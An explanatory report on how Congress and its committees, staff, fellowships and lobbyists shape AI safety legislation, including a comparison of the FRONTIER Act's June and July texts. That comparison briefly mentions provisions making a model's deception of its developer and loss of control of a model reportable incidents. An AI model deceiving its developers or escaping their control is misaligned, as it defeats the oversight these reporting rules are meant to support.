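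That count understates the power of petitions, because leaders sometimes schedule a bill to avoid one. More recently, in November 2025, a petition forced a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein, which Speaker Johnson had resisted for months, and the bill became law a week after the 218th signature. Signatures would be harder to get for an AI safety bill. The 107 Democrats who asked Johnson in September for votes on AI safeguards are about half of what a petition needs, and from January they would have to defy their own party's leaders to sign. If all 173 Republicans signed, they would still need 45 Democrats.

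Members can also add a proposal to another bill through a floor amendment. In the House, amendments must concern the bill's subject, and the Rules Committee usually decides which ones get a vote. Senators can offer unrelated amendments to most bills, but the majority leader can block them by filling the available slots first. Floor amendments are most likely to succeed where the rules prevent this, as in reconciliation. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill, although the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had championed the moratorium.

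Party leaders can get around a chair most reliably, because they can bring up a bill that no committee has approved. In 1964, Senate leaders put the House's civil rights bill directly on the calendar to keep it away from the Judiciary Committee, whose chair, James Eastland, opposed it. The bill became law that summer. Leaders use this power sparingly because they need the chairs' cooperation on other bills. Even for the chip controls in this year's NDAA, they first asked the relevant committee chairs for their consent.

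A chair's support doesn't guarantee a law. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. None became law, even though Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, placed them among the chamber's "highest priorities", according to Newsday.

Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a faster route to the floor for bipartisan bills that a committee has approved. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that these bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass. That is more than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so the change would save time but wouldn't help a bill with narrow support. It would also make committee approval more valuable, which would give chairs more influence.

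### Who will chair

A steering committee recommends House Democrats' committee chairs, weighing merit, length of service and commitment to the party's agenda, and then all House Democrats vote. Length of service counts for a lot, so a committee's senior Democrat usually gets the post.

In the week of the election, more than 50 advocacy groups tried to influence these choices. They wrote to Schumer and Jeffries asking them to keep allies of large technology companies from chairing the committees that handle AI. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, names four organizers: Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and The Tech Oversight Project. They set three tests for a chair:

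- support binding rules over voluntary pledges;
- oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws;
- refuse money from the industry's super PACs.

The groups wanted these tests to apply to people such as Zoe Lofgren of California, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts* describes complaints that she had worked with Obernolte on a bill for voluntary AI standards. That bill is weak evidence of how she would treat binding standards, since members often support both. After the election, FedScoop still described her as poised to lead the Science Committee, and she said she would bring back the committee's AI bills if they failed this year.

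The largest change for AI safety may come at Senate Commerce, where Maria Cantwell of Washington is likely to replace Cruz as chair. In October she published principles for AI law that include safety standards, continuous testing and reporting of serious failures. Cruz could remain useful to her, since Democrats will still need some Republican votes. He told the Associated Press in November that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

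### The dispute over a new AI committee

Several Democrats think the existing committees can't handle AI, whoever chairs them. Sen. Gallego asked Senate leadership for a bipartisan select committee in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning (Sen. Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico followed on 24 September. A *select committee* is one that a chamber creates for a particular purpose, and it can write bills only if the chamber gives it that power.

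The proposal became part of the contest for Senate majority leader in November. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had endorsed neither candidate, asked both Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for a plan to regulate AI. In his letter (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he suggested a Senate select committee that would "complement" the existing ones and keep constant public attention on AI. He also presented it as a way to make Democrats the party voters trust on the issue. Van Hollen replied that he preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers, which would leave legislating to the existing committees.

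Luján made the most detailed argument for a select committee. He argued that AI touches national security, biotechnology, energy, financial markets and other subjects, so no existing committee sees all of it. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports Luján's view that caucuses and task forces have taught members about AI but can't build up expertise or carry out sustained oversight. The Center for American Progress bases its case on urgency in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which presents a joint panel as the best hope of acting in time on AI systems that do AI research. Obernolte, a Republican, was also pushing for a House select committee in early 2025, Axios (2025) reported.

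Committee leaders were less enthusiastic about a select committee. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports that Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". It also reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see the specifics, and that Bernie Sanders, who will probably chair the health, education and labor committee, did not endorse the idea. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions.

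Protecting turf is a self-interested reason, but there is a better case against a new panel. The existing committees already have staff who know the drafts and have negotiated over them. A new committee with power over legislation would have to start again, and one without it could absorb members' time without being able to move a bill. Earlier AI panels give some support to this worry:

- Schumer held nine closed forums in 2023, and his bipartisan working group then recommended at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy helped to stall AI legislation. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. So few bills pass in any case that it is hard to tell how much the closed doors mattered.
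- The House's bipartisan task force of 2024 had 12 members from each party, according to Rep. Jeffries's office (2024). It published its proposals that December, and Johnson then declined to reconvene it. House Democrats set up a commission of their own in its place, which Rep. Lofgren's office (2025) announced.

The House's select committee on energy independence and global warming is a closer comparison. Speaker Nancy Pelosi created it in 2007 over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. To settle the dispute, House leaders let the new committee investigate and hold hearings but not write legislation. The House passed a major climate bill in 2009, but it went through Energy and Commerce, after Henry Waxman had defeated Dingell for the chair. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Republicans closed the select committee in 2011. The change of chair probably helped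 the bill more than the select committee did.

A select committee without legislative power can still help produce a law if a standing committee cooperates. In March 2024, the leaders of the House's select committee on China introduced the bill to force the sale of TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law in April. A House AI panel could work the same way, but it would need the cooperation of the committee chairs who are now lobbying against it.

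A House panel would also be easier to create, because the Democratic majority can set one up by a simple majority vote, while a Senate resolution can be filibustered and a joint committee needs both chambers. Solender and Curi (2026), in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*, wrote on 30 November that Jeffries "is creating" a select committee. That was probably premature, because a day later Lau and colleagues reported only that he had declined in October to rule one out. Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December without taking a position. Lawmakers had not decided on a new Senate committee as of 4 December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

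Representatives George Whitesides of California, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Don Beyer of Virginia launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November with 26 other members. Eight of the 29 are Republicans. A caucus is an informal, voluntary association, so it can't report bills or issue subpoenas. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides's office, describes plans to endorse bipartisan bills, bring in developers and officials to brief members after serious incidents, and give members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to contribute. The caucus's influence will depend largely on members with power elsewhere, such as Lofgren and Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence.

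### Hearings, letters and subpoenas

Committees can also influence companies and agencies without passing legislation. Any member can send a letter, but the recipient doesn't have to answer. In August 2026, for example, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models, after it made Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of the company's models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an answer within 30 days.

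A letter from a committee chair carries more weight than one from another member because a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, may follow. After the Hugging Face breach, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that Hawley was announcing an investigation by a subcommittee he chairs, while Blumenthal, a member of the minority, could only request information.

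The inquiry into Nvidia shows how much control a chair has over a committee's work. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, arranged a closed interview for early December. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted a public hearing but could only ask Mast to hold one. The House Intelligence Committee did not take part, and Himes blamed its chair, Rick Crawford. Meeks and Himes will probably make such decisions themselves from January.

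Oversight can change a company's conduct before anyone testifies. Lau and colleagues report that before Huang's appearances, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. Congress was also considering chip restrictions for the NDAA, so the hearings were not the only pressure on the company.

Committees can't always enforce their subpoenas. If a witness refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold the witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. Subpoenas are therefore weakest against the administration and companies it wants to protect. According to The Rio Times, the White House counsel has already warned Robert Garcia, the likely chair of House Oversight, that his planned investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

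Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, collect lawmakers' statements about what they plan to investigate. In late November the likely chairs talked mostly about Nvidia and the administration:

- Himes wants to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips got to China despite export controls.
- Frank Pallone, Meeks, Jamie Raskin and Garcia asked Trump what he knew about Huang's relationship and what the White House said to Nvidia's board before it reinstated him.
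- Elizabeth Warren wants answers from Nvidia's executives and board about the company's compliance with export controls.

Lofgren plans to focus the Science Committee on cuts to research agencies and the government's purchases of stakes in private companies. Democrats have also signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which affects frontier developers more directly. Such an inquiry could show how often incidents like the Hugging Face breach happen, and whether companies report them promptly when no law requires it.

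## Congressional staff and outside expertise

The members who lead these investigations next year will leave most of the work to their staff, who find witnesses, read documents and write questions. Staff also do most of the bill drafting, so a company or safety group that wants to change a bill usually approaches an aide first.

### Who works for whom

| Staff | Whom they serve | Their part in a bill |
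|---|---|---|
| Personal office | One member | Advise the member on every subject, meet constituents and lobbyists, develop the member's own bills |
| Committee | The chair, or the senior member of the minority | Prepare hearings, negotiate text, write the version for markup |
| Leadership | The Speaker or another party leader | Plan the schedule, count votes, settle the contents of large packages |
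| Office of the Legislative Counsel | Any member or committee of its chamber | Turn policy instructions into legal text, without taking sides |

A House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff. Many of them work in the district on constituents' problems, which leaves a handful for legislation. A single aide usually covers AI along with several other subjects. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that apparently no House member had a personal aide who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who helped launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, was recruiting a fellow to be the first.

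Irwin says technical knowledge comes mostly from committee staff. They brief the committee's members, and each member's own aides then adapt the advice to that member's priorities. Moran sits on none of the committees that handle the major AI bills, so he gets little of this help. The majority party hires most committee staff, so starting in January, Democrats will choose most of Congress's few AI experts.

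### Numbers, pay and experience

The House employed 8,831 staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). That is growth of less than 5%, while the country's population grew by about half. Jobs also moved from committees, where staff specialize, to personal offices, where they mostly can't.

In 2024, the median legislative assistant in a House member's office earned $78,605 and the median legislative director earned $120,715 (both in 2025 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. An AI company can pay a good engineer several times as much. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira estimate in *Congressional Brain Drain* (2020) that staffers spend an average of about three years in Congress.

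LaPira, Lee Drutman and Kevin Kosar collected research on the consequences in *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020). Its contributors define congressional capacity as the people, knowledge, time and technology that Congress needs to do its constitutional job. They argue that Congress let its own expertise decline while the executive branch and the lobbying industry grew. Inexperienced aides came to depend on outsiders for information, and ordinary members on their party's leaders.

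The decline is well documented, but its effect on legislation is harder to establish. Party polarization grew over the same decades and would have made it harder to pass laws even with twice the staff. A shortage of experts also can't explain why the FRONTIER Act has not reached the floor. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, as Saxena notes. Staff and expertise probably matter more for the quality of a bill's text than for whether it gets a vote.

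Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative aides in AI policy, says aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing else. *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the Transformer article that quotes him, reports that company briefings often fill the gap. Hiring 100 technical staff at a legislative director's median pay would cost about $12 million a year before benefits. Kosar points out that Congress could fund this at any time, but few members want to defend a larger staff to voters who think it is already too large.

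### After the Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created its own staff of technology experts, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports for committee leaders, overseen by a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties. A new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. Critics had complained that its studies often came too late to help with the bills they concerned.

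The office cost $22 million in its last year, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) argues for rebuilding the office. A new office would need to work faster than the old one, because frontier developers release new models several times a year.

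The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took over part of the job in 2019. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, and Kosar calls it "better than nothing". GAO can examine a program in depth, usually after a committee asks or a law requires it to. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the private organizations that check AI developers remain independent of the industry.

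The Congressional Research Service works on a shorter timescale. Its analysts answer members' questions in confidence, write background reports and summarize bills, but they don't recommend policies. They have fallen behind on the summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* reports that the service tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that under 3% of the models' summaries met its standards. In June 2026, its director asked Congress for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers. Congressional staff also use AI, sometimes carelessly. A summary of one House member's amendment reached the Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

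### What staff believe about voters

Staff can also badly misjudge public opinion in their boss's district or state. In 2016 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and 101 replied. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) compares the aides' guesses about constituents' support for five policies with estimates from large public surveys. The policies included background checks for gun buyers, limits on carbon emissions and a higher minimum wage.

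The aides guessed poorly. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks, but 92% of the aides underestimated support for them. Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, and aides with more contact with business groups made larger errors.

Only about one in ten of the aides the researchers contacted took part in the survey. It found an association, which doesn't establish that business groups caused the errors, and none of its questions concerned AI. Still, an aide who tells a safety group that voters in the district don't care about AI may be guessing. District polling could correct the guess, though an aide should be wary of a poll that an advocacy group paid for and worded.

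### From an outside proposal to bill text

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published two versions seven weeks apart, and comparing them shows how an outside idea becomes legal text. Under one of the act's main provisions, the government would license private *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) to judge whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophe are good enough.

A group with an idea like this usually gives an aide a short memo, sometimes with suggested wording. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, claims to have developed the verification model and promotes it to policymakers across the country. But the sponsors' staff could have learned of the idea elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Virginia legislators had already considered licensing verification organizations and had settled for a study.

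Companies also supply legislative wording. By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had given a few congressional offices its own complete draft bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's published policy framework written as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, includes his statement with hostile commentary.

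Parts of Anthropic's draft closely resemble the FRONTIER Act. Both define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and both give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by order, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the company's draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act but said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. An aide short of time could borrow most of such a draft without noticing how much the need for a judge's approval would limit the Commerce Department.

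The sponsors' staff next have to agree on the policy. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws. Lori Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, and the two offices then negotiated intensely for months. Any outside proposal raised in these talks had to be compatible with a deal on state law.

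The Office of the Legislative Counsel then writes the legal text. Its attorneys ask about points that a memo can leave open, such as which official enforces a duty and when a growing company becomes subject to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, that timing depends on the company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, measured on the first day of each month.

Comments on the draft come next. The agency that would run a program often gives *technical assistance*, private advice on whether the text would work. Companies and advocacy groups send objections and suggested edits. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June and said they would gather views from industry, researchers, workers and the public, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible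 Innovation immediately attacked the preemption clause.

### How a definition or threshold can change unnoticed

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July also differed from the June draft in ways unrelated to preemption.

| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has revenue above $50 million | Trained, or began training, such a model; no minimum revenue |
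| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Who needs an IVO to judge its safeguards | Large developers | "Very large" developers: over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm need not come from one incident | Harm must come from a single incident |
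| Model that deceives its developer | Not a reportable incident | Reportable if it happens outside a test for deception and shows materially greater catastrophic risk |

Rep. Lori Trahan's staff published a summary with each version, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* in June and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Neither compares the two texts, so the changes are easy to miss without reading the summaries side by side.

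A developer that earns $1.5 billion a year and spends $3 billion a year on AI development would earn $4.5 billion and spend $9 billion over three years, below both thresholds for a "very large" developer. Under the June draft, an IVO would have judged whether its safeguards were adequate. Under the July bill, it would need only an annual audit of whether it follows its own published plan, and the auditor would need no license, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. A developer with a weak plan could pass that audit, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans.

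The words "single incident" may matter more, because the definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must plan for and when the government can suspend a model. If a model helped criminals carry out ten separate attacks that killed ten people each, the June definition could cover the 100 deaths, but the July definition would not, because no single attack killed more than 50 people.

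Some changes strengthened the bill, although others weakened it. A start-up with almost no revenue now has to publish a report on each new frontier model, and developers have to report some kinds of deception by their models.

Other problems appear only in the full text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

- The Commerce Department may "increase" the computation and money thresholds, but has no power to lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.
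- Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident, but the bill's 22 definitions don't include "loss of control". Whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach could depend on that phrase.
- The thresholds count the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, and the bill defines an affiliate as a company linked to the developer "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. A court might well reject that reading, but a company near a threshold would have a reason to argue for it.
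- Several cross-references point to lettered subsections, such as "subsection (l)", in a section that numbers its definitions. The letters match the numbers in order, so they are probably left over from an earlier draft.

The last of these is just untidy, but careful staff fix problems like the others before markup. Congress doesn't require offices to disclose who suggested a change, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a new threshold came from a company, a safety group or the sponsors themselves.

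### The chair's version

The text can change again in committee. The chair's staff often prepare a substitute that replaces the whole bill at markup. Goldberg's *Four Versions of the Same Bill* compares the texts of a boxing bill that went through this in 2026. The House bill defined a new kind of boxing organization as one that runs its titles and rankings without relying on outside bodies. The Senate version let it rely on them, which reversed the definition. A requirement for regular MRI scans of fighters had disappeared before the House voted. In the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, replaced the text again, and the committee adopted four amendments from Cantwell.

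Ordinary members often learn of such changes late. James Curry's *Legislating in the Dark* (2015) draws on interviews, his own time in a House office and data on several hundred major bills. He argues that party leaders and committee chairs gain power because their staff know the text first. They can increase this advantage by releasing a bill shortly before the vote, changing it at the last moment or writing it in language that few people can follow. Members without time to read the bill then depend on their leaders' account of it. In 2009, for example, the sponsors of the House climate bill released a roughly 300-page amendment at around 3 a.m. on the day of the vote.

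Curry found that members were more likely to vote with their party when leaders had restricted information about a bill. Part of this link may exist because leaders have more reason to hurry a bill when they already expect a party-line fight. House rules now generally require 72 hours between the release of a bill and the vote, but the majority can waive this rule. An AI provision added to a must-pass bill in the last week may therefore get almost no independent reading, and a safety group that hasn't kept in touch with committee and leadership staff will probably find out about it after the vote.

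### Fellowships and the dispute over them

Fellowship programs place technical experts in congressional offices that can't afford to hire them. The nonprofit TechCongress had funded 140 fellows by February 2026, its 11th year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The fellows work for members, committees and party leaders, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a larger program since 1973. It has roughly 30 congressional fellows a year, most of them funded by scientific societies. Most of its other fellows work in federal agencies.

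The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the most controversial of the three, focuses on AI and biotechnology. It trains fellows and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the institute's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

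In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The article raised the objection that the fellows' network wanted Washington to focus on the danger of an AI catastrophe, which could crowd out other concerns about AI. It also objected to the network's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might gain from the rules the network favored. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that a licensing system for AI would entrench the few large companies able to comply with it. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, called the network's influence covert.

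Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and that the foundation had no part in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to The New American. That addresses direct control, but a donor can have influence without choosing the fellows if it funds a program whose applicants mostly share its concerns. A better defense is that members of Congress choose whether to accept a fellow and can ignore the fellow's advice, and that the alternative may be an aide who learns about AI from the companies' lobbyists.

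Companies have also funded congressional fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a small group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. Those companies had a more direct financial interest in AI laws than Moskovitz did, although donors who believe they are preventing a catastrophe may try just as hard to influence legislation. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

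Fellows are few. TechCongress has averaged about 13 a year, while the House has more than 9,000 staff. But if almost no personal office has a full-time AI aide, one fellow who understands the subject can have disproportionate influence, especially on a committee that is drafting a bill.

Direct evidence that fellows change legislation comes mostly from the fellows themselves and concerns subjects other than AI. Victoria Houed told Roll Call that during her TechCongress fellowship she worked on a broadband bill and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander helped the Senate Small Business Committee draft proposals to renew a research funding program. Horizon's fellows have probably done similar work on AI, but a clause that exists because of one of them would be much better evidence of their influence than a list of the offices where they worked.

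The outcome since 2023 doesn't fit the strongest version of the charge. Congress has not passed a licensing system for AI models. The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that check developers, not the models, and it puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. A smaller influence is still possible, for example on which risks the bill covers. Its definition of catastrophe is close to the dangers that Open Philanthropy's grantees had long emphasized, but California, New York and Illinois had already used similar definitions, so the drafters could have taken theirs from state law.

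Under the June draft, before an outside fellow, contractor or consultant could do AI work for a federal agency, both that person and the head of the agency would have had to certify that the person would not perform inherently governmental functions. The rule would not have applied to fellows in Congress.

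## Registered lobbying: rules, spending and gaps in disclosure

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires companies that lobby the federal government to disclose what they spend and which subjects they raise, but they don't have to publish the text they hand over. The public learned from the press, not a government disclosure, that Anthropic had given congressional offices a complete draft bill. Most figures for the AI industry's lobbying come from LDA reports and are easy to misread.

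### Who has to register

An organization must register if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than a set amount on lobbying. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the main definitions:

- A *lobbying contact* is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official, on a client's behalf, about a subject such as a bill, a rule or a government contract.
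- *Lobbying activities* are these contacts plus the planning, research and other work that supports them.
- A *lobbyist* is a paid person who makes more than one contact for a client and spends at least 20% of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities, over any three-month period.

Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, agency heads and many other political appointees. Most career civil servants aren't covered. A developer's call to the Commerce Secretary about testing rules is a lobbying contact, but the same call to a career scientist at CAISI normally isn't.

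A full-time employee works about 520 hours in three months (13 weeks of 40 hours), so the 20% threshold is 104 hours, or one day a week. Suppose an AI company's policy director spends 30 hours meeting congressional aides and 80 hours preparing for the meetings. Her 110 hours of lobbying activities make her a lobbyist. If she prepares for only 70 hours, her total is 100 hours (19%) and she isn't a lobbyist, even though she spends the same 30 hours with aides.

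For outside consultants, the test counts only the hours they work for a given client. A consultant who spends 5 of her 20 hours for a client on lobbying (25%) is a lobbyist, while one who spends 35 of 200 hours on it (17.5%) isn't, despite lobbying seven times as much.

The financial thresholds for registration are low. Since January 2025, an organization with its own lobbyists has had to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm has had to register if it earns more than $3,500 a quarter from a client. The old thresholds were $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law (2025), which adds that registration usually depends on lobbying contacts and time spent lobbying rather than on these amounts. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* explains that the same thresholds apply to charities and advocacy groups, and that they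 require disclosure but don't limit how much a group may lobby.

An organization can lobby extensively without registering if it divides the work. The House guidance describes a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time on lobbying, while another spends 25% of his time on lobbying but contacts no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

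### What quarterly reports contain and omit

| A company's report gives | It leaves out |
|---|---|
| An estimate of total spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | How much the company spent on each subject |
| The subjects its lobbyists worked on, with bill numbers | Whether the company supported or opposed each bill |
| Whether they contacted the House, the Senate and particular agencies | Which members, aides or officials they met, and when |
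| The names of its own lobbyists | Executives and advisers who don't meet the definition of a lobbyist |

When a chief executive flies to Washington to meet an official, a registered company has to include the cost of the trip and a share of the executive's salary in its reported lobbying spending. It doesn't have to name the executive unless lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports, citing three sources, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day to top officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An LDA report wouldn't disclose those conversations, even if Nvidia listed Teter as a lobbyist.

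Strategic advice is also hard to trace in lobbying disclosures. A former senator can tell a company whom to approach and what to offer without legally being a lobbyist, as long as he approaches nobody himself. The company should include his fee in its reported lobbying spending if the advice supports its lobbying, but the report won't name him.

Most public campaigning falls outside the reports. In another of the guidance's examples, a corporation pays for a lobbying plan and for advertisements that urge people to contact their representatives. Under the LDA's own definitions, the corporation must count the cost of the plan but not of the advertisements. The AI industry's advertising campaigns and its contributions to super PACs and nonprofits are not lobbying under the LDA either. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes multimillion-dollar AI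 advertising campaigns and nonprofits working alongside the industry's super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms.

The reports are also not due until 20 days after the quarter ends, so companies have until 20 January 2027 to report what they spent on lobbying while Congress was negotiating this year's chip controls.

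The House and Senate officials who receive the reports can ask about errors, but only the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the law. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) found that most lobbyists could document the key elements of their reports. Because the audit covered only filed reports, it couldn't identify people who should have registered and didn't.

### Three accounting methods

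The law lets any organization calculate its lobbying spending using Method A, which follows the LDA's definitions. Charities can instead use Method B, and businesses and trade associations can use Method C. Both rely on definitions in the tax code.

The tax definitions include state lobbying and appeals to the public, which Method A leaves out, but they cover fewer executive branch officials. An organization that chooses a tax method must use it for the whole calendar year and can't subtract its state lobbying or public appeals from the total. Two companies that did the same things could therefore report different amounts.

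According to Infobae (2026), Nvidia used the tax method in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the LDA method. Nvidia reported $2.15 million and Anthropic $2.11 million. These totals don't show which company spent more on federal lobbying, because Nvidia's may include state lobbying.

### What the companies spent

| Company | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
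| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | Usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | About 2.3 | 2.69 | At least 2 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | No more than 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.1 (nine months) | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

*Millions of dollars. Approximate entries are estimates from companies' half-year totals or usual spending.*

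The 2025 totals for the four largest spenders come from Bloomberg data in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except Microsoft's, which is the half-year total in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* minus the second-quarter figure. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) provides the second-quarter figures and Anthropic's 2025 total, and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) adds Nvidia's figure. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the third-quarter ranges for Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

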